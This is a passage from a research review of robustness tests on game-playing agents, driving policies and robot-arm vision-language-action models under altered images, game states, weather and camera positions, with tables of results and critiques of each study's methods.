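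| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tilted perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These numbers do not support the claim. The adversarially trained agents did worse than the ordinary one in 11 of 24 comparisons, better in 8 and equally well in 5. They were never worse by more than 0.04, but they were better by at least 0.09 in four comparisons. Under blur in BankHeist, the ordinary agent lost almost all of its score, while SA-DDQN lost almost none. The comparison was also poorly suited to finding a disadvantage, because Korkmaz kept the sizes of change that had already driven ordinary agents close to the minimum score, which left little room for other agents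 to do worse.

Her better evidence comes from varying the size of the changes. When she raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20 grey levels, the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed, while the ordinary agent's barely dropped. SA-DDQN and RADIAL don't normally train for uniform brightening of more than three grey levels, so their failure to protect against it is unsurprising. But the ordinary agent had no such training and still performed well, which suggests that the training itself created the weakness.

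An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), offers a possible mechanism. It computed the smallest image changes that alter the actions of SA-DDQN agents and of ordinary ones. For SA-DDQN agents, these changes consisted more of broad, smooth variations across the image and less of fine detail. That would explain why uniform brightening harms them and why blur, which removes fine detail, may not. It does not explain why RADIAL failed under blur in BankHeist. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) adds that robust training replaces an agent's sensitive directions with different ones, which fluctuate more over time. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Korkmaz's original claim: adversarial training makes an agent fragile to different changes, and whether the agent ends up better or worse depends on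 which change it meets.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to replying to Korkmaz in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They credit her with looking beyond tiny pixel changes, but object that people can notice some of her transformations and that newer defences can undo others by reconstructing the original image. The first objection matters for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but not for a crooked camera, which harms the policy whether or not anyone notices. The second objection matters more for safety, because it means an agent's fragility may be partly fixable without retraining.

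### Changing the game instead of the picture

In all these experiments, the game itself stayed the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) left the picture undistorted and instead changed the game, mostly to make it easier, by altering its memory. In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, but they made it stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but the DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. The agent had apparently been inferring the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, a misleading cue like the brake light on the dashboard.

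In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Agents from three of the six algorithms tested scored between 27 and 33 in normal traffic but 0 when all the cars were stopped. The score of another algorithm, IMPALA, rose from 33 to 35. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, while that of PPO, another common algorithm, stayed about the same.

About 130 people played 15 of the games, first in the original form and then with one alteration. On average, they improved in 13 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10. The researchers chose alterations that most agents handled badly, so the comparison shows a difference between people and agents but can't be used to estimate how often a random simplification breaks an agent. Some alterations also helped agents. For example, DQN's score in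 StarGunner roughly quadrupled when certain enemies stopped moving.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, made changes closer to what a household robot might meet. Their agents cook and serve onion soup in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen. Before each game, the researchers made up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. They chose the changes either at random or with an algorithm that looks for harmful ones. Averaged over their six kitchens, the scores were:

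| Training | Standard kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random clutter alone lowered the ordinary agents' scores by almost nine-tenths. RADIAL gave little protection and lowered the score in the tidy kitchen by a third. Training from varied starting states worked much better and barely lowered the tidy-kitchen score. Wang and Liu's own method first trains the agent to act in a changed kitchen much as it would in the standard one, then continues reinforcement learning from a mixture of starting states.

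The broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests 20 algorithms under 220 kinds and sizes of change in simulated walking, object handling, navigation and vehicle control. Fourteen of the algorithms are designed for robustness. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, their average lead over the six standard algorithms shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. The kind of change a method was designed for did not fully predict where it did best. For example, a method trained against disturbed observations also did best when actions were disturbed.

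Chen and colleagues also combined changes in two tasks, a hopping robot and an arm that pushes an object. Altered physics lowered scores more than any other single change. Delayed signals cut the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. With all the changes at once, two of the strongest robust methods scored less than half of their normal score. Tests that vary one condition at a time would miss this effect.

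### How far the results apply to cars

These experiments show that an agent can play well and still fail after a trivial change, and that an agent robust to one change may not be robust to another. Game agents' failure rates cannot be applied to cars.

An agent's view of an Atari screen is fixed, so before the test it has never seen an image shifted by even one pixel. That shift is 1.2 per cent of the width of an 84-pixel image, equivalent to 23 pixels in a camera image 1,920 pixels wide. A car's camera shakes and tilts with the car, so its recordings already contain small shifts. Developers can also add different roads and weather to the training data, which affects how fragile a driving policy becomes. Korkmaz also applied each change to every frame of the game, which is more like a camera mounted crookedly for the whole drive than a few seconds of glare.

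Larger pretrained networks may fail under different changes. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model on a simulated task, inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the most severe level of blur, its performance fell to only a third of normal. Changing the brightness altered the pixels about seven times as much but barely reduced performance, so for this model the size of a change to the image was a poor predictor of its effect.

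These experiments cover only one step between a fragile policy and an injury, the policy's errors, and a high score can hide unsafe behaviour. When Chen and colleagues had a simulated robot arm open a drawer, two policies both reached 99.6 per cent of the reference performance, but one stayed within the safety limit for the arm's joints in 84 per cent of its attempts and the other in none.

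## Experiments on driving policies in changed conditions

Researchers test driving policies much as they test game-playing agents. They train a policy, change the conditions and compare the scores. Driving policies work from images of streets, and the newer ones build on networks pretrained on large collections of pictures. How far a policy's score drops depends mainly on what changes, and a policy that does worse in one kind of test may not do worse in another.

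### How the tests work

CARLA is a simulator that draws streets, cars and pedestrians with computer graphics, like a video game. Jia, Yang and colleagues used it to build *Bench2Drive*, a closed-loop test in which the policy has to complete 220 routes among traffic that reacts to it. Each route is about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026).

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that finishes a route but hits one car scores 60. The success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction.

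VISTA, another closed-loop simulator, takes camera images recorded on real drives and recomputes them for the position the policy has steered the car to, so they stay close to photographs.

NAVSIM also uses real drives, but it is open-loop. The policy plans the next four seconds from one moment in a recording, and software checks the plan against the recorded movements of other road users, who don't react to it. The usual score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100:

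PDMS = 100 · NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. The terms in brackets reward a time margin before any collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a plan that leaves the road scores zero. A drop in the average from 90 to 80 may come from ten more zeros in every hundred scenes or from slower plans throughout, so the score alone doesn't show how many crashes occurred.

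Researchers change the conditions by picking scenes with different weather, blurring or darkening the images with simple filters, or having a generative model repaint a street in rain or snow. Filters and repainting change only the camera images, not the road's grip. The policies tested are research models, and manufacturers combine theirs with other software, so the failure rates below are not those of any car on sale.

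### Five factors, up to three at a time

Amir Mallak and Alaa Maalouf, in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured which natural changes matter most. Their main policies learned in VISTA from drives on rural roads, in summer, in dry weather, by day, with cars as the other road users. They then changed one, two or three of these five factors and ran 100 episodes in each condition. An episode was a success if the policy lasted 200 simulator steps without a failure such as a collision or leaving the lane. Averaged over the policies, single changes reduced success by these amounts:

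| Change | Loss of success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 7% |

Policies trained in other conditions sometimes lost far more, with drops of 67 per cent from night to day and 85 per cent from autumn to spring. However, the study's autumn policy learned from a single recording, so scarce data may explain its loss as much as the season does. Losses from several changes did not simply add up. The loss was 29 per cent for city and night together, slightly less than for either alone, but 81 per cent for going from spring to summer and from day to night together.

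The type of network made a large difference. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, succeeded in 40.4 per cent of episodes across the changed conditions. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, reached 57.2 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf also trained small transformers on the outputs of large pretrained networks (DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2) that were kept frozen (unchanged during training). These policies did much better but took longer to compute each decision. The last column shows how far a car at 100 km/h travels in that time.

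| Policy | Success in changed conditions | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | about 7 ms | 0.2 m |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms | 0.5 m |
| With DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms | 1.1 m |
| With CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms | 1.9 m |
| With BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms | 65 m |

The simulator lets every policy make one decision per step, however long the computation takes. At 30 steps per second, an episode lasts under seven seconds, and on a real road the BLIP-2 policy would make fewer than three decisions in that time. Using DINO gives most of the improvement with a delay a car could tolerate. Because the episodes are so short, failing in 11.5 per cent of them amounts to roughly one failure per minute of driving in changed conditions.

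The BLIP-2 policy did much worse on urban roads by day than its averages suggest. With a single factor changed, it succeeded in only 60.6 per cent of episodes there, compared with 92 to 98 per cent in the other four conditions. It succeeded in 84.8 per cent of episodes in the city at night and 99.1 per cent on rural roads in snow. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see. Or the night-time recordings may show easier streets, since VISTA depends on real drives and no two are alike. The policy's average rose slightly, from 87.6 per cent with two changes to 89.8 per cent with three, because the two-change average includes the city by day with animals (63.6 per cent) and the three-change average includes nothing comparably hard.

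### The same street with a different picture

To isolate the effect of appearance, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, used an image generator to repaint 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles each while preserving the layout. The resulting benchmark, navdream, includes heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, dust and motion blur. It also includes styles that resemble a vintage photograph and toy-like graphics, so its average score does not measure the effect of weather alone.

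They tested three planners on five styles using EPDMS, an extended version of the NAVSIM score. LTF, which computes a path directly, fell from 84.5 on the original images to 76.0. DiffusionDrive, a diffusion policy, fell from 87.3 to 80.4. GTRS-Dense, which scores a large set of candidate paths and picks the best, fell from 87.9 to 82.9.

Some of the safety terms changed more than these modest declines in the total suggest. LTF's collision term fell from 97.8 to 94.7, which more than doubled its distance from a perfect 100. GTRS-Dense lost points mostly on progress, and in one repainted scene it planned to almost stop. Part of that loss may be reasonable caution, since a human driver would also slow down in heavy snow.

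*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on vision-language-action models. The researchers applied nine corruptions to the images of all 12,146 scenes in a NAVSIM test set. The scores below are PDMS. Where a model has versions with and without reinforcement learning, the scores are for the version with it. DriveBase+ is the researchers' own model.

| Images | DriveBase+ | ReCogDrive-8B | Qwen-Drive | WAM-Flow | OneVL | NoRD | AutoVLA |
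|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.3 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| Blur | 90.9 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 87.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| Motion blur | 90.9 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Half brightness | 91.0 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 84.1 | 80.4 |
| Overexposure | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| Noise | 90.7 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
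| Heavy compression | 90.4 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| Fog | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 86.2 | 79.9 | 59.2 |
| Rain | 89.2 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 84.8 | 87.6 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Snow | 86.0 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 56.9 |

Most models lost only a few points under most corruptions. AutoVLA lost about a third of its score in fog and snow, although it was within two points of the best on unchanged images. In snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of tested models and versions reversed their order from the unchanged images. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the scores of two plans less than a metre apart can differ by 50 points or more if one plan just crosses a threshold.

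A small loss in score does not always mean that a model is robust. Fu and colleagues cite a version of NoRD trained only by imitation as an example of a model whose losses are small because it makes little use of the camera. It scored only 76.6 on the original images, lost an average of 0.3 points under motion blur, compression and noise, and scored slightly higher in simulated rain.

Computing time is a problem here too. On a data-centre processor, DriveBase+ took 0.58 seconds per plan, AutoVLA 1.5 seconds and OneVL 4.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in the time OneVL takes to produce one plan.

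### The same street with a different situation

A policy can also fail when its view is clear but the situation is new. Bench2Drive rarely reveals such failures. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the benchmark's official training set as covering 44 kinds of situation in 23 weather conditions. The test routes also have 44 kinds of situation, so policies can do well by memorising them.

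Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, therefore built 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes of a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard situation and the other an altered version of it, such as an obstacle of an unfamiliar shape. Across seven learned policies, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes. The four strongest policies, and a set of hand-written rules that the researchers extended to show that the routes can be solved, did as follows:

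| Policy | Input | Standard routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, pretrained vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Hand-written rules | Information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Of these policies, PlanT 2.0's performance dropped the most, and better vision would not have helped, because it receives exact positions instead of images. At construction sites, it had apparently learned to change lanes when it met traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, its score (a combination of driving score and success rate) dropped from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. The cones and the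 sign were misleading cues, like the brake light on the dashboard, but they were part of the road layout.

Scores fell most where the policy needed a behaviour that is rare in its training data, such as waiting in front of a fully blocked road or staying behind people walking in the lane. In these situations the combined score of the four policies fell by 54 per cent on average, and SimLingo hit the pedestrians in 87 per cent of its runs. The score fell by 34 per cent when the policies had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by only 7 per cent when they had to brake for unfamiliar things, including animals and stop signs with stickers on them. The policies did best with harmless objects beside their path.

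Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Newer software has reduced the losses in the simulator. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a runtime system that selects driving tasks from current observations raised the success rate of a policy called AutoMoT on these routes from 64 to 89 per cent. The developers had extended the system to the benchmark's unusual conditions, so the rise in driving score on held-out routes, from 79 to 92, is more informative.

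### Do scores on recordings predict driving?

Navdream and GWMDriveVLA's corruption tests are open-loop, and such scores matter for safety only if they predict what happens when the policy actually drives. The older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, does not. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared it with closed-loop driving scores for seven methods. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt, with an error of 0.92 metres, had the highest, 65.9. The rank correlation was −0.36, which with seven methods is indistinguishable from zero. (It would be −1 if smaller errors always went with better driving.)

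PDMS did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive across eight methods. The progress term alone reached 0.83, while the collision term reached only 0.45, partly because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Some methods still ranked differently on the two measures. SafeDrive, which had the best safety terms, was third by PDMS and fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties for slow driving, but the scoring rules they used for this comparison count slow driving separately, so that explanation is doubtful.

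The comparison also covers only unaltered images, so it does not show that a policy losing ten points of PDMS in simulated snow would lose a similar amount in a closed loop, where errors can compound.

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the separate comfort score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97.

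Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the same image changes on recorded drives and in closed loop on a real car. They trained a small steering network on 150 drives along a public street, altered recorded images in about 40 ways and measured how much the steering commands changed. Then they applied the same alterations to the live camera stream of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h. The steering error on recordings had a moderate rank correlation (0.56) with the failure rate on the street, but none of the five most harmful alterations on recordings were among the five most harmful on the street. On recordings, artificial raindrops caused more than twice the average steering error of image compression, yet the car finished the route with the raindrops at full strength and oversteered with the compression.

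### Which training choices helped

Frozen pretrained features gave the largest gains against changes of appearance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of each planner: one with standard training, one that also trained on five of the repainted styles, and one that used frozen features from DINOv3, a newer relative of DINO, and never trained on repainted images. They tested all of them on the other five styles. The figures are the loss of score compared with the original images:

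| Planner | Standard training | Also trained on other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

With a smaller DINOv3 model, LTF's score on altered images fell by 2.2 per cent when the pretrained network was frozen and by 7.5 per cent when it was also trained on driving data. The two versions scored the same on the original images, so a test without altered images would not have shown the difference. The test styles were absent from the driving data but perhaps not from DINOv3's training pictures, which probably included snow and rain.

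Pretraining does not guarantee robustness, though. SimLingo and AutoVLA both build on pretrained models and had some of the largest performance losses in the tests above.

Training on altered images helps most against the same alterations. Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on a mixture of ordinary, blurred and darkened images. Its average loss under blur and darkening fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, and it did no worse on unchanged images. For motion blur, compression and noise, which it had not trained on, the loss shrank by only 0.61 points, and nearly all of that improvement was on motion blur, the alteration most similar to ordinary blur. DriveBase+, which combines this training with a larger vision-language model, still lost 5.3 points in snow, compared with 5.8 for ReCogDrive-8B. When the researchers added motion blur, compression and noise to DriveBase+'s training, it became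 more robust to stronger versions of those alterations too.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on robustness. It raised the ReCogDrive models' scores on unchanged images by more than four points but did not make the models clearly more or less robust. It made Qwen-Drive more robust and NoRD less robust. Reinforcement learning on clean images also undid part of the benefit that one policy had gained from earlier training on blurred and darkened images.

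Training on more recordings helped Mallak and Maalouf's vision transformer, but by less than their headline figure of 11.8 points. That gain is from 5 spring recordings to 14 summer ones. When all the recordings came from summer, going from 5 to 14 raised the success rate from 52.4 to 57.2 per cent. The choice of recordings mattered about as much as the number. A policy trained on five winter drives in snow succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes with one factor changed, against 65 per cent for one trained on five summer drives, although the summer policy did slightly better over all conditions.

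Training on more varied conditions helped the BLIP-2 policy where it was weakest. After training on rural roads at night as well as by day, its success in the city by day rose from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent, though with 100 episodes per condition, chance may account for part of that. Adding urban drives to the training set raised success in the rainy city from 79 to 93 per cent. With the wider training, success on rural winter roads in snow fell slightly, from 99 to 94 per cent. Giving policies the last 16 frames instead of one did not help, but these versions completed only about 60 per cent of episodes even in the conditions they had trained on, so they are a poor test of whether memory is useful.

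Other researchers let the model adapt while it drives, as in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), or add laser and radar sensors, as in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025).

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether training on artificial image changes helps in real weather. They retrained their steering network on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, then drove the original and retrained versions three times in each of four conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops on the glass. The original completed 1 of 12 runs and the retrained version all 12, even though the artificial effects were crude imitations of the real ones. Both versions had been trained on the 450-metre street used for the test, and the car never went faster than 20 km/h. Even if the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with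 a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

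## Experiments on robots, and the record of robots in use

Like driving policies, learned policies for robot arms turn camera images into movements. Researchers run most tests in simulation, where a failed attempt does no physical damage.

Experiments usually start with LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a tin of soup in a basket. Developers train a policy on 50 demonstrations of each task. The policy receives a written instruction and, in most cases, images from a scene camera facing the arm and a wrist camera next to the gripper. The best vision-language-action models complete more than 95 per cent of the tasks, but the test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations.

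### Seven changes to a tabletop task

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made the test scenes differ from the demonstrations in seven ways:

- Camera: they moved the scene camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees on the spot.
- Start pose: the arm began with different joint angles.
- Instruction: a language model reworded the task, for example by adding chatty and irrelevant detail.
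- Light: they varied its colour and direction, the highlights and the shadows.
- Background: walls and work surfaces got new textures.
- Noise: they blurred or otherwise degraded the images.
- Layout: they added unfamiliar objects or moved the target object.

They tested ten models and variants of models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Original | Camera | Start pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
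|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
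| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Across the ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points on average, changing the arm's starting pose by 60, and changing the background by 23. The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2 per cent to 15.8 per cent when the camera moved and to 6.6 per cent when the arm started in another pose. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 92.4 per cent of attempts with new backgrounds.

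The wrist camera explains part of the spread in results. Moving the scene camera doesn't affect it, so a policy that uses both cameras still receives one familiar view. With the scene camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time with the wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without it. Fei and colleagues also credit varied training data and name π0 as an example, but π0's success rate fell more than any other model's when the robot started in a new pose.

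The paper describes the changes as modest, which fits some better than others. A person steering the arm by remote control would certainly notice a camera twice as far away, but could probably still do the task. In tests with OpenVLA-OFT, success under two changes at once was consistently lower than it would be if their effects were independent.

### Remembered positions

Fei and colleagues also blacked out cameras to test what the policies relied on. Success fell to almost zero when both cameras were blacked out, so the models do depend on images. With only the scene camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts. Their use of the wrist camera may explain why new lighting did them little harm, since lighting changes its close-up view less.

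The layout changes were of two kinds: adding unfamiliar objects to the table and moving the target object. Five of the models did nearly as well with the added objects, but success dropped sharply when the target object moved. The policies seemed to have learned where the object usually stands.

With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on tasks that involve picking out an object, and clearly worse only on long, multi-step tasks. When the researchers replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup. A good score with reworded instructions therefore doesn't prove that a model understands language, because a policy that ignores the words would also get one.

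*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) uses a mask to hide part or all of the target object from the cameras for at least some of the task, instead of moving the object. Six models still succeeded in 81 to 93 per cent of attempts, compared with 93 to 99 per cent with a clear view. They succeeded in only 37 to 46 per cent when the scene required different actions, such as opening a closed container before putting something in it.

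*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes models that carried out the usual grasp even when the target was missing, but cautions that this alone does not show they had memorised the movement. A model could also infer the position from the rest of the scene. The difference matters little for safety, because in either case the arm reaches for where the object ought to be. The object's usual position is a misleading cue, like the brake light on the dashboard.

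A small experiment on a real robot arm found a similar link between objects and actions. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. Two existing models, π0.5 and OTTER, did both tasks almost perfectly but failed when told to rotate the banana. The researchers' own model, which processes the object's location and the skill separately, could rotate the banana.

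### Faults in the middle of a task

A robot at work also has to cope with late commands, faulty position sensors and things that block its view. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, imposed 22 disturbances on seven models, each at three strengths, in 13,200 episodes per model. Overall, the models kept between 50.2 and 64.6 per cent of their undisturbed success rate. These five disturbances were among the most harmful:

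| Disturbance | Success kept, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Wrong readings of the gripper's position and angle | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
| Delayed actions | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Irrelevant clauses added to the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |

Covered images, wrong position readings and delays reduced every model's success rate by at least 40 per cent. Blur and extra clauses made some models fail almost every time, while others kept about 70 per cent of their success. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60 per cent under mild blur and 2 per cent under strong blur, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68 per cent throughout. When actions were delayed by five control steps, the seven models kept 16 to 45 per cent. Delay weakens the feedback that stops errors from compounding, because the error has changed by the time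 the robot corrects it.

Covering part of the image was the worst disturbance in LIBERO-MOR, although masking the target did little harm in *LIBERO-VPro*. The shapes in LIBERO-MOR covered 10 to 40 per cent of the picture and could hide the gripper as well. When the *LIBERO-VPro* tests masked the gripper or its point of contact, success fell to 16 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and to between 48 and 72 per cent for the other five models. These policies apparently depend more on seeing the robot's own hand than on seeing the object. Outdated images from one of the two cameras cut success to between 17 and 35 per cent. Tests on a real arm, with 200 attempts in all, showed broadly similar weaknesses.

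*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on tasks in which objects shifted, obstacles appeared or cameras moved after the arm had started to move. Their success rates fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. The most robust policy, LingBot-VA, fell from 98.5 per cent to 81.8 per cent. It succeeded far more often when the camera moved during the task (60.8 per cent) than when the camera was out of place from the start (6.3 per cent), possibly because it had already done part of the task from a familiar view.

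### Why a moved camera does so much damage

Most of these policies take images from a camera and output movements relative to the robot's base. The conversion between the two depends on where the camera is, but a policy trained with a fixed camera learns it only for that position. If someone then turns the camera 15 degrees around the base, a policy still using the old conversion would send a 40-centimetre reach about 10 centimetres to one side, unless it corrected the movement along the way.

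In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm with five tasks, including wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. With their method, CamVLA, the policy expresses movements relative to the camera and estimates the camera's position from the image. Each figure below is the success rate over 300 attempts.

| Model | Camera in place | Turned 5° | Turned 10° | Turned 15° |
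|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

Turning the camera 15 degrees reduced π0's successes from 190 to 48, even though the training data came from five camera positions. CamVLA recovered only part of the loss, and it already had part of its advantage over π0 when the camera was in its original position.

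Another remedy is to train on several views of the same moment. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded demonstrations on a real robot with three synchronised cameras. They trained one policy on all the views in the ordinary way and another with an added penalty whenever two pictures of the same moment led to different actions. With the cameras used in training, the two policies succeeded 80 and 79 times in 90 attempts. From three new camera positions, the ordinary policy succeeded 48 times in 90 and the one with the penalty 67 times.

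The gain depended on the task. From the new positions, the robot took headphones off a stand in 5 of 30 attempts with ordinary training and in 14 of 30 with the penalty. Most of the remaining failures happened near contact, where the new view hid the thin headband and a slight error in the approach spoiled the grasp. With the penalty, the robot closed a laptop lid, a task that tolerates more error, in all 30 attempts.

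In simulation, the same researchers also tested a policy trained with one fixed scene camera and no wrist camera. Rotating the camera in place by 2 to 10 degrees cut the policy's success rate from 91.1 to 45.7 per cent, so the result does not depend on extreme camera positions.

A third approach corrects the camera images without changing the policy. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) used a network that redraws each image, in about 37 milliseconds, to show the view from the original camera. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 92.4 per cent of attempts after small shifts of the scene camera and 45.0 per cent after large ones. With redrawn images, it succeeded in 92.5 per cent even after large shifts. The method requires the new camera's position, so it helps after a planned move but not after an unnoticed bump. Heo and colleagues also found that the wrist camera, which protects a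 policy when the scene camera moves, can halve success if it shifts by 3 centimetres.

### How much of the gap has closed

The finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. In 2025, OpenVLA-OFT solved 69.6 per cent of them, the most of any model that had not trained on such alterations. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model from Microsoft Research and several universities had reached 94.6 per cent by November 2026.

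| Tasks solved (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on the alterations | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56.4 | 92.8 | 78.4 | 91.1 |
| Start pose | 31.9 | 30.3 | 73.6 | 93.0 |
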